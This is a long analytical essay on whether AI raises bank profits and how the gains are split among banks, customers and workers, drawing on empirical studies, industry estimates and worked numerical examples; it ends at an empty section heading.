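A gain of 12.6 points is too large to credit to AI alone, since the average margin in the sample was 12%. Only 19 companies outside technology had reached the top score, so a few unusual ones can change the result. For example, the heaviest users seemed to have lower market values relative to their assets, largely because shares in two of them, Align Technology and Paycom, fell when demand for their products weakened. The drop at a score of 3 is also uncertain, because when companies are compared only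 with others in the same sector and year, it shrinks to 1.7 points and could be due to chance. No bank had reached the top score by 2025, so the study includes no bank at the profitable stage.

Higher productivity does not guarantee higher profit. *AI Innovation and Firm Performance in the Medical Device Industry* (2026) found that each additional AI device was associated with about 5% higher labour productivity. Profit margins also seemed to rise, but that result did not hold under a stricter statistical method.

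Executives report modest gains. In a McKinsey survey published in November 2025, 39% of companies said AI had raised their operating profit, usually by less than 5%, according to a summary by Harvard's Belfer Center. In a Deloitte study two months later, 40% of companies reported cost savings and 20% higher revenue. Both firms sell advice on AI, so they have little reason to understate its benefits.

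Part of the disagreement between studies comes from how they define adoption. Castellacci (2026), in *From the firm- to the application-level*, reviewed 44 studies of AI in firms and found that only four recorded what the firms used it for. A bank may use one AI system to cut call-centre costs and another to sell investments, and an average of their effects is a poor measure of either. A yes-or-no measure of adoption also leaves out how much a firm uses AI. Among organisations that had ChatGPT Enterprise by June 2025, the amount of text ChatGPT produced grew about fourfold by March 2026, but a yes-or-no measure would show no change.

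### When one firm's gain is another's loss

Even a perfect study of adopters would not measure the whole industry's gain. Suppose ten identical banks each earn a profit of 10. One adopts AI, which lowers its costs by 1 and helps it win customers worth 2 in profit from the other banks. Its profit rises to 13, while the other nine lose 2 between them and earn about 9.8 each. Comparing the adopter with its rivals would give an estimated benefit of about 3.2, but the industry's total profit has risen by only 1. If all ten banks adopt AI, none can win customers this way, and each gains at most 1.

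In *Competing with Robots* (2020), Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo studied 55,390 French manufacturing firms, of which 598 bought robots between 2010 and 2015. Those 598 firms became more productive and hired more people, but they expanded at the expense of their competitors. Total employment in their industries fell, so looking only at the adopters would have given the false impression that robots create jobs.

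A recent study of AI shows a similar gap. Acharya, Shao and Xu (2026), in *AI, Productivity, Innovation*, which excludes financial firms, estimate that AI raised total factor productivity by 8.9% at firms that adopted it, lowered it by 0.7% at firms that didn't, and raised it by 0.6% overall. If the overall figure is a weighted average, adopters make up about 14% of the total:

*0.14 × 8.9 − 0.86 × 0.7 ≈ 0.6*

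The first term is about 1.2 and the second about 0.6, so the losses at other firms cancelled roughly half of the adopters' gain.

Babina and colleagues found that industries that invested more in AI had higher total sales and employment, at least among listed companies, so the adopters were not only taking business from each other. But larger companies gained most, and the industries became more concentrated.

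A firm that adopts AI can keep its lead longer if it has something its rivals can't buy. Castellacci gives the example of the accounting firm KPMG, which bought an AI assistant from the software company SAP and gave it KPMG's records of past software projects. Coding errors fell by half, and consultants said they saved about 90 minutes a day. Competitors can buy the same assistant but not those records. Large banks also have valuable records, but a bank gains little advantage from them if its rivals' records are just as good.

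### What studies of banks have found

Research on older technology gives little reason to expect that AI will easily raise bank profits. Elena Beccalli's 2007 study of 737 European banks in the late 1990s found little link between total spending on information technology and profit. Banks that spent more on outside services, such as consulting and training, did better, while those that spent more on hardware and software did worse.

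Kikuchi used a method called synthetic difference-in-differences to estimate that adopting generative AI lowered US banks' ROE by 4.28 percentage points. Like the earlier comparison of call centres, this method subtracts the change at banks without AI from the change at banks with it. It weights the non-adopting banks so that their average ROE moved in the same way as the adopters' before 2023. It also gives more weight to the earlier quarters that best predict later results. For example, if the adopters' ROE then fell from 12% to 9% while the comparison group's rose from 11% to 12%, the estimated effect would be −3 − 1 = −4 percentage points. The two groups' ROE can start at different levels, as long as it would have changed by the same amount without AI.

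| | Adopters | Comparison banks | Estimated effect on ROE |
|---|---|---|---|
| All banks | 10 | 36 | −4.28 points |
| Largest quarter | 4 | 8 | −1.29 points |
| Other banks | 6 | 28 | −5.17 points |

The estimate therefore comes from 46 banks, although the paper describes a dataset of 809. With only ten adopters, one or two banks that had a bad year for reasons unrelated to AI could change the result a lot.

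It is also doubtful that these ten banks were the ones using AI. Kikuchi's keywords include "digital transformation" and "robo-advisor", which a bank could mention in its filings without using generative AI, and a comparison bank could be using AI without mentioning it. How often banks mention AI depends partly on what investors want to hear. At 13 large banks, AI came up nine times as often in earnings calls about the last quarter of 2025 as in those a year earlier, according to FXC Intelligence.

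The timing makes the comparison less reliable. Kikuchi counts banks as adopters from the first quarter of 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank failed and the US Federal Reserve had just raised interest rates from near zero to almost 5% in a year. The method can remove shocks that affect all banks equally, but higher rates hurt banks more if their depositors were quick to demand higher interest. If the ten adopters had more of these depositors, their profits would have fallen further than other banks' even without AI.

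Kikuchi's quarter-by-quarter results suggest that something other than AI was lowering these banks' ROE. It was already 3.1 points lower than expected in the quarter before they first mentioned AI, and it improved afterwards. The method is supposed to show no difference before adoption. A bad period that began earlier is a simpler explanation than Kikuchi's, which is that the banks were already paying to prepare for AI.

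The results by bank size don't support Kikuchi's theory either. Kikuchi predicted that large banks would suffer more because their old systems are harder to connect to AI, but found that smaller banks suffered about four times as much. Kikuchi attributes this to economies of scale, which is plausible.

In a second model in the same paper, AI adopters had a return on equity 0.42 points higher. Kikuchi says this is because better banks choose to adopt AI. That explanation is incomplete because the model already controls for permanent differences between banks.

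Finally, banks probably don't spend enough on AI for it to lower their ROE by 4.28 percentage points. Tripathi and colleagues report that financial institutions plan to spend 2% of revenue on AI in 2026. For US banks, that would be about $22 billion at 2025 revenue. Even if the banks wasted all of it, their ROE would fall by only about 0.7 points. A fall of 4.28 points would require a loss of about $136 billion before tax, or 13% of revenue.

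In *AI Innovation and Bank Performance*, Ni, Nyhoff and colleagues (2026) counted the AI patents of 31 large US banks from 2015 to 2024. Banks with more patents had better-quality loans, but higher operating costs and lower profits in the short run. This disadvantage was smaller at banks that used AI throughout the firm. Cuts in staff and branches seem to explain part of the link between AI patents and profits.

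This is indirect evidence against the idea that cutting staff with AI quickly raises profit. Patents measure what a bank invents, but most banks buy their AI from suppliers. A bank that files many patents may also be spending heavily on other research. The better loans could raise profits later, because fewer borrowers would default.

AI may also increase operational losses, which do not appear in a technology budget. McLemore and Mihov (2025) found that large US banking groups with more AI-skilled staff lost more per dollar of assets to fraud by outsiders, problems with clients and system failures, including some very large incidents. The link was stronger at banks with weak risk management, so a bank could reduce these losses by improving its controls.

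### Why profits might fall before they rise

Some sceptics expect AI to lower profits at first and raise them later, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve. The table applies this pattern to the hypothetical bank from earlier, which has revenue of 100 and a profit of 40. In this example, the bank spends heavily for two years and the gains arrive gradually.

| Year | Cost of AI | Gain from AI | Profit | Total gain or loss so far |
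|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 37 | −3 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 39 | −4 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 42 | −2 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 43 | +1 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 43 | +4 |

Yearly profit passes its old level in year 3, but the bank does not recover its spending until year 4. A study that ends after year 2 would show that AI costs the bank 2 a year, while one that compares year 4 with year 0 would show that AI adds 3 to yearly profit.

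Accounting makes the dip in profit larger, as Dimon pointed out, because firms record most of their AI spending as an immediate cost. Yu and colleagues found no clear link between AI use and capital spending, probably because most companies rent AI instead of building it. If the bank could treat 2 of its first-year spending as an investment and write it off over four years, its first-year profit would be 38.5 instead of 37, though it would have spent the same amount of cash.

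People can use the J-curve to excuse almost any bad result. Suppose the bank's gain stays at 2 and it has to keep spending 3 a year. Its accounts for the first two years would be the same as in the table, but the project would never pay off. Low profits at AI adopters are therefore weak evidence that higher profits will follow. Tracking the same banks for several years to see whether the gains arrive would provide better evidence.

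Competition can also flatten the later part of the curve. If rivals adopt AI and the bank loses 2 of revenue a year from year 4, its profit rises only to 41, and it breaks even at the end of year 5. A bank can still benefit from AI when its profit barely rises. Without AI, this bank would have lost the same revenue or more, and its profit would have fallen to 38 or less.

### What banks are spending, and what they have to show for it

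JPMorgan's technology budget of nearly $20 billion is about 11% of its 2025 revenue. That budget pays for the bank's ordinary computer systems as well as AI. According to American Banker, the bank planned to raise its total spending by $9 billion in 2026, partly to invest in AI.

JPMorgan has also begun to control its spending on AI models, although the amount is still small. In PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Wants Employees to Go Easy on AI Usage* (2026), finance chief Jeremy Barnum says that staff don't need the newest and most expensive model to summarise an analyst's report. This spending could rise as staff use AI more. The total amount of text that ChatGPT Enterprise produced for its customers grew sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. If a bank's use grew that much, the price would have to fall by 86% to keep its bill the same.

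BNP Paribas, the largest French bank, expected AI to bring it €750 million in lower costs and higher revenue in 2026, according to S&P Global (2026). That is about 1.5% of its yearly revenue of roughly €50 billion. Financial institutions plan to spend an average of 2% of revenue on AI. If BNP spent that share, its AI would cost more than it brought in that year, as one would expect early in a J-curve. Tripathi and colleagues mention another bank that aims to gain $1 billion from eight AI projects, or about 5% of its net income.

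These are targets, and the industry's accounts do not yet show large savings. Tripathi and colleagues found that banks' operating costs had barely fallen relative to their assets between 2020 and 2025, despite heavy spending on technology. In the US, operating costs were about 2.4% of assets in both years. Headcount at financial institutions worldwide grew by about 2% a year from 2022 to 2025. Banks' cost-to-income ratios did improve, but mainly because income grew faster than costs.

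BCG sells advice on reorganising banks, so it has an interest in showing that they have more reorganising to do. It says that banks can recover the cost of a major overhaul in three to four years and describes clients with much larger gains, including an Asian bank whose fee income from wealth management rose by 30%. It does not compare these clients with similar banks that did not use AI. The industry-wide figures are more reliable because they come from published accounts, but they end in 2025, before banks had the AI agents available in late 2026.

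Chinese banks are the main exception. Their operating costs fell from about 1.0% of assets in 2020 to 0.7% in 2025, which Tripathi and colleagues attribute largely to digital technology and AI. But their net interest margin fell from 1.7% to 1.3%, which cost them more than they saved, and their return on tangible equity fell from 10.1% to 8.2%. The drop in costs relative to assets may overstate their productivity gains, because a bank that makes larger loans can increase its assets without doing much more work.

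## Whether competition passes the savings to customers

Chinese banks cut their costs but lost more from narrower interest margins. The government was also pressing banks to lend at low rates, so margins would probably have fallen without any new technology. The narrower margins are therefore weak evidence that borrowers received the savings. To find out whether customers gain from automation, we need to know what happens to prices when costs fall and nothing else changes.

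### How much of a saving reaches the price

Economists calculate pass-through by dividing the fall in price by the fall in the cost of serving one more customer. Suppose banks sell international payments that cost them $4 each, and customers buy more as the price falls:

*price in dollars = 10 − millions of payments sold*

Under perfect competition, any bank that charges more than its cost loses its customers, so the price is $4. If AI cuts every bank's cost to $3, the price also falls to $3, and pass-through is 100%. A monopolist earns the most by setting its price halfway between its cost and the highest price that anyone would pay:

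*monopoly price = (10 + cost) ÷ 2*

Its price falls from $7 to $6.50, so pass-through is 50%.

Most banking markets lie between these extremes. In a standard model, a few banks each decide how many payments to sell, and the price depends on the costs of all of them:

*price = (10 + sum of the banks' costs) ÷ (number of banks + 1)*

| Four banks | Price | First bank's profit | Each rival's profit |
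|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $5.20 | $1.44 million | $1.44 million |
| Only the first bank saves $1 a payment | $5.00 | $4.00 million | $1.00 million |
| All four save $1 a payment | $4.40 | $1.96 million | $1.96 million |

While the first bank is ahead, customers get only 20 cents of each dollar it saves, and its profit almost triples. Once its rivals catch up, customers get 80 cents, and the first bank loses most of its extra profit but still earns more than it did before AI. In this example, Dimon's argument that banks cannot keep the gains is roughly right, but only after rivals catch up.

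The 50% figure for a monopolist depends on a straight-line demand curve. With other demand curves, the share of savings a monopolist passes on can range from below 50% to above 100%.

The formulas also include only costs that rise with each extra payment. If AI lets a bank shrink its head office, processing another payment still costs the bank as much as before, so it has no immediate reason to lower its price. Customers benefit from these savings only if higher profits attract new competitors or if existing ones compete harder.

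### Computers, share trading and banking apps

The classic evidence that customers gain from office technology is a 1996 study by Lorin Hitt and Erik Brynjolfsson. They used data on about 370 large US firms from 1988 to 1992 and found that computers raised productivity but did not make the firms that spent more on them unusually profitable. Any firm could buy computers, so competition would have removed most of the advantage of owning them. Hitt and Brynjolfsson also estimated that computers had created a lot of value for consumers.

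Hitt and Brynjolfsson estimated what computing was worth to firms from how much more of it they bought as it became cheaper. They did not observe what customers paid, and assumed instead that firms bought computing on their customers' behalf. That is reasonable in a competitive industry, but it assumes part of what needs to be shown, that customers receive the benefit. The result for profits is more direct, though gains that did not become profits could also have gone to employees.

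Share trading is a clearer case because we can see the price. American stockbrokers charged fixed commissions until regulators ended the practice in 1975. Computers then made orders cheaper to handle, and the internet let customers enter their own. Charles Schwab, a large US broker, charged about $30 for an online trade in the late 1990s and $4.95 in 2017. In October 2019 it cut the price to zero, and its main rivals followed within about ten days. Automation made these cuts possible, but deregulation and new competitors also contributed.

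Schwab could afford free trades because it expected to lose only 3% to 4% of its revenue by offering them. It earned more than half of its revenue from interest, largely by investing customers' idle cash. Competition eliminated the commissions that customers compared, but Schwab still paid them little interest on their cash, which few of them noticed.

Mobile apps helped banks compete in places where they had no branches. Research covering 2010 to 2019 found that an app raised the number of counties where a bank made mortgages by 86%, while the number of counties where it had branches did not clearly change. Simply comparing banks with and without apps could mislead, because banks that are already growing may be more eager to build one. The research instead relied on differences in network coverage. AT&T was the only US network that carried the iPhone in its first years, so banks whose customers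 lived where AT&T had better coverage than Verizon had more reason to build an app, regardless of their own plans.

New lenders don't always charge less, even though more lenders in a county should mean more competition. Greg Buchak and three colleagues found in 2018 that online mortgage lenders in the US charged about 0.15 percentage points more than similar lenders, or $450 a year on a $300,000 loan. Borrowers seemed to be paying for convenience. The gains from apps were also uneven, because banks that adopted them made a smaller share of their loans to people on low incomes.

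### Why finance has stayed expensive

If competition had passed on the savings from a century of new technology, financial services should have become much cheaper. Thomas Philippon, an economist at New York University, found in 2015 that they had not. He added up the yearly income of the US finance industry, including its pay and profits, and divided it by the amount of money it handled:

*unit cost = income of the finance industry ÷ loans, shares, deposits and other assets it manages or arranges*

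In a simple case, savers earn 3%, borrowers pay 5%, and the unit cost is the 2% difference. Philippon found that the unit cost stayed between about 1.5% and 2% over 130 years, even as telephones, computers and electronic trading arrived. Guillaume Bazot found similar costs in Germany, France and Britain.

One objection is that the industry's mix of borrowers changed. Lending to a young company or a household with a poor credit record costs more than lending to a railway, so the cost of each type of loan could have fallen while the average stayed constant. Philippon adjusted for this and the cost was still fairly flat, but any such adjustment involves judgement. The measure also leaves out some improvements in service, such as being able to pay a bill at midnight, which benefit customers even if the bank earns as much as before.

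Rising asset prices create a bias in the other direction. If house prices double, a typical mortgage may grow from $200,000 to $400,000 while the paperwork stays the same. A lender that still earns 2% a year now gets $8,000 instead of $4,000 for similar work, so customers can pay more even when the percentage is flat.

Philippon's later work gives more support to the idea that customers gain. In 2016 he still found financial services surprisingly expensive, but in 2019 he reported that their unit cost had fallen in recent years because of technology and more competition in parts of the industry. Savings may therefore reach customers after a long delay. High unit costs also don't prove that shareholders kept the gains, because the industry's income also covers its employees' pay.

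Banks have more power over depositors than over share traders, because few people change banks to earn a little more interest. Itamar Drechsler, Alexi Savov and Philipp Schnabl showed in 2017 that when the US Federal Reserve raises interest rates, banks raise deposit rates by only about half as much. The gap between the two rates widened more in counties where fewer banks competed. This was true even among branches of the same bank, so differences in how much each bank needed deposits could not explain it.

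A bank can even pay old and new customers different rates. In January 2025 a US regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, sued Capital One over two very similar savings accounts. It alleged that the bank had kept the older account at 0.3% while raising the newer one to as much as 4.35%, and that this cost customers more than $2 billion in interest. At those rates, $10,000 would earn $30 a year in the older account and up to $435 in the newer one. Capital One denied wrongdoing, and the bureau dropped the case the next month under new leadership.

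The latest results suggest that banks are sharing some of their gains with customers. Dallerup and colleagues estimate that the money banks hold or manage for customers grew by 8% to 9% in 2026, revenue from clients by 6.5% to 7.5%, and profit by 9% to 11%. At the midpoints, customers paid about 1.4% less for each dollar held or managed, while banks earned about 1.4% more profit on it. These are early figures, and AI is only one of many things that affect them. The average price would also fall if customers moved money into products with lower fees.

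### Whether the largest banks can keep more

A large bank can spread the cost of an AI system over more customers. A system that costs $1 billion a year would take about 0.5% of JPMorgan's revenue, but 10% at a bank with $10 billion in revenue. Citigroup's Jane Fraser told analysts in July 2026 that AI would "drive scale economics", according to PYMNTS. If smaller banks cannot match these systems, the largest banks could remain in the profitable case shown in the middle row of the table above.

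Size has not guaranteed high returns so far. The four largest US banks all spend billions on technology, but in 2024 JPMorgan earned 18% on its equity, Wells Fargo 11%, Bank of America just under 10% and Citigroup 6%. The average for all insured US banks was between 11% and 12%, so Bank of America and Citigroup did worse than the industry. JPMorgan's high return may come more from its mix of businesses and its management than from its size.

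Market shares support the largest banks' case better. JPMorgan's share of US retail deposits rose from about 9% in 2019 to about 11% in 2024, partly because it bought First Republic, a failed bank, in 2023. Federal law generally bars a bank from buying another if it would then hold more than 10% of the country's deposits. The largest banks therefore have to win most new customers directly, which is harder if they offer poor prices.

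The evidence from banking apps is mixed on whether scale helps. Larger banks built apps with more features, but mid-sized banks grew fastest after they launched an app, probably because it let them reach customers who would once have chosen a bank with more branches. Many smaller banks bought their apps from suppliers, and they can now buy AI the same way.

Financial-technology companies may do more than small banks to limit the largest banks' power. Dallerup and colleagues report that revenue at the 1,000 most valuable of these companies grew by about 22% a year between 2021 and 2025, compared with 5% at the 1,000 most valuable banks. The companies now earn about a sixth as much as those banks. In the US, 21 of them applied for banking licences in 2025, up from one in 2024. Some earn very high returns, so customers have not yet received all of the savings from their lower costs.

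### AI that works for the customer

AI can also lower bank profits without reducing any bank's costs, if agents move customers' idle cash to accounts that pay more. The average US checking account pays 0.1%, while other accounts pay 3.3% to 5%, according to *Is an Agentic Bank Run Coming?*, a note from the asset manager Apollo. At 3.3%, a customer who moves $10,000 earns $330 a year instead of $10. The bank must either match the better rate or replace the deposit with more expensive funding.

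This would weaken the habit that gives banks their power over depositors. Banks could recover some of the lost income by charging for checking accounts, many of which are free because the deposits are so profitable. They could also keep paying low rates to customers who don't use agents.

Estimates of how much profit banks could lose differ because they cover different products and assume different behaviour. A chart in McKinsey's *Banking’s AI angst*, drawn from the firm's 2025 review, puts the potential fall in profits at 27% for consumer deposits, 34% for credit cards and 9% for banks as a whole. According to finews.asia's *McKinsey*, the 9% fall is about $170 billion and applies if banks fail to adapt.

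McKinsey's newer, smaller estimate is that AI agents put $75 billion to $160 billion of global payments revenue at risk, according to Mukherjee (2026) in *AI agents are coming for your bank's easy money*. The largest part in its main scenario is $65 billion of interest income on deposits. *AI agents threaten bank profits* (The Jerusalem Post, October 2026) describes a separate Reuters calculation for the US alone. Americans hold about $3.8 trillion in savings accounts, and if competition raised the average rate from 1.9% to about 4%, banks would pay $79 billion more a year.

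| Estimate | Amount | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| McKinsey, 2025, all banking worldwide | $170 billion of profit | Banks don't adapt |
| McKinsey, 2026, deposits worldwide | $65 billion of interest income | McKinsey's main scenario |
| Reuters, 2026, US savings accounts | $79 billion of extra interest | The average rate rises to about 4% |

The Reuters figure for one country is higher than McKinsey's for the world because it assumes that savers as a group get close to the best rate. It is better read as the amount savers could gain than as a prediction of what they will gain. It equals about a fifth of US banks' 2025 pretax profit and would offset two-thirds to nine-tenths of the savings that McKinsey's cost projection implies for those banks.

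Other large estimates count the deposits that could move, which are much larger than what banks would lose. McKinsey has said £700 billion could leave low-interest accounts in Britain, according to The Business Index's *Jamie Dimon Warns Savers Off the AI Bots That Threaten Bank Profits* (2026). Paying one percentage point more to keep that money would cost banks £7 billion a year. Customers keep about $1.6 trillion in interest-free accounts at JPMorgan, Wells Fargo and Bank of America, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Wake Up $1.6 Trillion in Sleepy Bank Deposits* (2026). They need some of that cash for everyday payments, but if they moved a quarter of the total into accounts paying 3.3%, they would gain about $13 billion a year.

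Both forecasters have a commercial interest in the subject, since Apollo sells investments that compete with bank deposits and McKinsey sells advice to banks. Vigna (2026), in *Those sleepy deposits that are 90% of your customers are waking up*, thought Apollo's forecast might be premature, but not by much. Crosman (2026), in *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say*, was more sceptical because of technical obstacles and depositors' habit of leaving their money where it is.

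Meta launched a personal agent called Muse in September 2026. It can read balances and transactions at more than 12,000 financial institutions through Plaid, which connects apps to bank accounts, but as of October it could not move money. Scalable Capital, a German bank, lets customers place trades through ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. Customers must approve each trade, and the assistants cannot make payments or withdrawals. HSBC and Ant Digital have tested an agent that found an online service and paid for it, but customers cannot use it yet.

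People seem to have become more willing to shop around for banks. McKinsey's 2025 review found that only 4% of Americans opening a checking account chose a bank they already used without looking at others, down from about 25% in 2018. *Thousands of Brits switch to Nationwide, Barclays and NatWest* (Dhanjal, 2026) reported that switching of British current accounts had reached a record high. Neither finding shows that AI was the reason. PYMNTS found that 37% of "AI power users" rely on AI as their main tool for managing money, but these people are unusually keen on the technology, and asking it for advice doesn't mean they will move their deposits.

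The best evidence on what agents might do comes from digital banking. Naz Koont, Tano Santos and Luigi Zingales found in 2024 that when US interest rates rose, banks with good digital services lost deposits faster and had to raise deposit rates more than other banks. Customers moved more money when it took only a few taps. With an agent, they wouldn't even need to compare rates, so the effect should be larger if people trust the agent and banks give it access.

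On 13 October 2026, three months after saying that customers would be the ultimate beneficiaries of AI, Jamie Dimon told analysts that JPMorgan would not let outside agents log in to customers' accounts. He warned against "rogue agents" (Hong, *‘You don’t want rogue agents’*, 2026). The bank still lets customers share their data through approved services such as Plaid. The financial news site 24/7 Wall St. (2026), in *Jamie Dimon warns AI agents accessing bank accounts shift liability to customers*, reported a further warning that customers who give an agent access could become responsible for misuse. By late November, other major US banks were giving customers similar warnings (Michelle, *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes*, 2026).

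Hong cites a Cloud Security Alliance research note about criminals who allegedly used three AI agents to break into at least 27 organisations and steal more than 600,000 credit card records. An agent that logs in with a customer's password is also hard to distinguish from a thief. US rules limit what customers lose when a thief empties their account, but generally protect them less if they handed over access. It is unclear how those rules apply to an AI agent.

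Warnings about liability also protect bank profits by discouraging customers from letting AI agents move their deposits. In the earlier example, the customer gains $320 a year by moving $10,000. If she were liable for the agent's mistakes, a 3.2% yearly chance of losing the whole sum would cancel that gain on average, and a cautious person would refuse even if the risk were much lower. Banks could let customers benefit safely by accepting agents that prove their identity and have permission for specific transfers. Meta and the software company Sierra are developing a standard for this. International Business Times' *Banks are closing the door to AI agents* (2026) reported in late October that US banks were limiting agents as competition for deposits grew.

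JPMorgan is also building its own version, called Smart Cash, which is meant to move clients' money automatically between checking accounts and higher-yielding products at the bank's brokerage, according to PYMNTS. Clients would earn more, and the bank would give up some profit on deposits to keep them. But a tool that searches only JPMorgan's products cannot find a better rate at a rival.

Technology companies could also take part of the gain. Mukherjee expects software firms such as SAP and Oracle to offer agents that decide where companies keep their cash. These firms could charge their users, or charge banks for sending them deposits. Competition between agents would then matter as much to customers as competition between banks.

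## What workers gain and lose when firms automate

A bank's employees can also receive part of the gain from automation, as higher pay or shorter hours. Others lose their jobs, and some people never get hired. Researchers need to measure these groups separately because an average can hide what happens to each. If a bank dismisses its lowest-paid clerks, average pay rises even if nobody gets a raise.

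### Workers whose employer automates

The most direct evidence comes from the Netherlands. *What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?* (Bessen, Goos and colleagues, 2020) followed workers from 2000 to 2016 using official records of their pay, days in work and benefits. Firms reported in a yearly survey how much they spent on automation from outside suppliers, such as self-service checkouts, warehouse systems and automated customer service. This spending usually came in bursts. Of 35,567 firms, 10,422 had at least one year in which automation took up three or more times its usual share of costs, and the researchers treated the year of a firm's largest burst as the year it automated.

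They then compared people who had worked at an automating firm for at least three years with similar people at firms that automated at least five years later. Firms that never automated would have been a poor comparison because their workforces grew about two percentage points a year more slowly.

Workers lost about 1% of a year's pay in the year their firm automated, and the yearly loss grew to 3% by the fifth year. Their losses over five years totaled 10% of a year's pay, or about €4,000. The published version, *What happens to workers at firms that automate?* (2025), reports a five-year loss of 9%. Benefits, mostly for unemployment, replaced about €600 of the €4,000. Older workers and those at small firms lost more, and some people retired early.

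These averages include people who kept their jobs. By the fifth year, workers at automating firms were leaving at a rate of 12.5% a year, compared with 8.8% in the comparison group. If the whole loss fell on one worker in ten, each would lose about €40,000, or a full year's pay.

Bessen and colleagues attribute the loss mainly to time out of work, which increased by about 13 days over five years. But 13 days is about 4% of a year, or 5% if we count only working days, so at average pay it would explain at most half of a loss equal to 10% of a year's pay. The people who lost work may have earned more than average, and daily pay may also have fallen slightly. A 1% fall lasting five years would cost workers another 5% of a year's pay and would be hard for the study to detect.

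The study by Bessen and colleagues has no results for banks because its survey excludes financial firms. The losses it found for workers after firms automated did not appear when firms invested in computers. Generative AI could have either effect, depending on how a bank uses it. A chatbot that helps staff write reports is more like a computer, while an agent that answers customers by itself is more like the automation in the study.

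American evidence covers office workers too. *Technology and Labor Displacement* (Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2023) compared the text of important patents with descriptions of the tasks in each job. It counted a technology as labour-saving if it resembled the job's routine tasks and as labour-augmenting if it resembled the job's other tasks. It used social-security records to follow workers' earnings from 1978 to 2016, even when they changed employer or occupation.

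Labour-saving technology lowered the earnings of workers of all ages in the affected jobs, with or without a degree. More than half of the average loss came from people who changed employer and took a large pay cut at the same time, which usually means they had lost their job.

When technology helped people do their work, total pay in the affected jobs rose, mostly because employers hired more people. New entrants earned more, but existing workers earned slightly less, especially if they were older or better paid than their colleagues. Kogan and colleagues think these workers' skills were specific to the older technology. A bank analyst valued for building complicated spreadsheets quickly could lose that advantage when everyone has software that builds them.

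Higher productivity raised the earnings of other workers in the same industry whose own tasks the technology did not affect. In *Technological Innovation and Labor Income Risk*, Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2020) found that innovation raised a firm's profits but also made its workers more likely to suffer large falls in earnings, mainly those who moved to another employer.

### When a worker loses more than the firm saves

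Losing a job costs a worker less if another employer will pay the same. But some jobs pay more than the worker could earn elsewhere, because of a union contract, licensing rules or an employer that pays extra to keep its staff. Economists call this extra pay a rent. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025), in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, argue that firms have the most reason to automate these jobs because replacing those workers saves the most money.

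Suppose a bank pays a clerk $54,000 and the clerk could earn $40,000 elsewhere. Software can do the same work for $48,000 a year.

*bank's saving = 54,000 − 48,000 = $6,000*

*clerk's loss = 54,000 − 40,000 = $14,000*

The bank gains from buying the software, but the bank and the clerk together are $8,000 a year worse off. The bank would have kept the clerk if the clerk had cost it only $40,000.

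The clerk in this example earns 35% more than the next-best job would pay. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that this was the average premium in the jobs American workers lost to automation between 1980 and 2016. Losing this premium accounts for about a fifth of the fall in these workers' wages relative to other groups. Automation's cost savings should have raised total factor productivity by 3% over the whole period, but replacing workers whose wages were higher than the cost of their labour to the economy cancelled 60% to 90% of that gain.

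These estimates depend on separating rents from rewards for skill. To identify rents, Acemoglu and Restrepo looked at how much more some industries pay similar workers and at how rarely people quit, since few people leave a job that pays unusually well. But employers may be paying for skills that the data don't record. If part of the clerk's $54,000 reflects such skills, the clerk could earn more than $40,000 elsewhere and would lose less from automation.

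Banks are a likely place for this kind of loss because finance pays well. Thomas Philippon and Ariell Reshef estimated in 2012 that American finance workers earned about 50% more in 2006 than similarly educated workers in other industries. They attributed about half of the rise in that premium to finance workers' greater risk of losing income, but the rest may include rents. A bank that automates well-paid analysts' work could therefore raise its profit by keeping part of that premium, even if it produces no more.

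### Workers who stay

People who keep their jobs could gain if AI makes them more productive and their employer shares the benefit, but so far there is little sign of this in base pay. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the US payroll company ADP to compare jobs by how much AI can affect their tasks. Among people who stayed at the same firm, pay after inflation rose slightly more slowly in the more exposed jobs. Young recruits' starting pay had no clear link to exposure. The records exclude bonuses and shares, which matter a lot in banking, so part of any gain could be missing. The Danish study found no change in pay, but chatbots saved little time there.

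The clerks who stayed in Cabot Bank's exceptions department did much better after the bank introduced cheque imaging, but they had also retrained for broader jobs. A worker who produces more in the same job may not get a raise, because the employer can keep pay the same unless the worker has a better offer.

AI can make a job more or less secure, depending on which of its tasks the firm automates. Suppose AI can do 30% of the work on average in each of two jobs. In the first, it can do 30% of every task. In the second, it can do one task completely and none of the others, so the worker can stop doing that task and spend more time on the rest.

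Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, studied American firms' use of AI from 2010 to 2023. They used AI specialists' CVs to learn what each firm's systems did, then matched those systems to the tasks in its jobs. A one-standard-deviation increase in a job's average exposure to AI lowered its share of the firm's employment by about 14.5% over five years. A one-standard-deviation increase in how concentrated that exposure was in a few tasks raised the job's share by about 7.5%.

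Firms that adopted AI also grew faster and hired more people. Hampole and colleagues tested whether AI caused this growth by using firms' hiring ties to universities, a method Babina and colleagues had used earlier.

Within firms, well-paid jobs that were highly exposed to AI shrank by about 3% relative to the least exposed jobs. Across the economy, growth at the firms that adopted AI made up for this loss. But business, financial and engineering jobs were hit hardest, and their share of employment fell by nearly 2% over five years. Growth would also protect bank workers less if the banks that adopted AI took business from other banks, whose staff would then lose work. Nearly all of these data predate generative AI, which can do more of an analyst's tasks and so leaves fewer other tasks for the analyst to move to.

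### How pay can rise while labour's share falls

Average pay depends on how much each worker produces and on how much of that goes to workers:

*pay per worker = value added per worker × labour share*

Pay can therefore rise while the labour share falls, if value added per worker grows fast enough. Prices stay the same in this example.

| | Before | After, same staff | After, two people leave |
|---|---|---|---|
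| Value added | 100 | 130 | 120 |
| Workers | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Pay per worker | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Total pay | 50 | 60 | 48 |
| Labour share | 50% | 46% | 40% |
| Left for owners | 50 | 70 | 72 |

If all ten workers stay, each gets a 20% raise even though the labour share falls. Owners receive 20 of the extra 30 and workers receive 10. If two workers leave, the other eight get the same raise, but workers as a group receive less than before. Average pay is the same in both cases, so it doesn't show this difference.

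### Pay at four large banks

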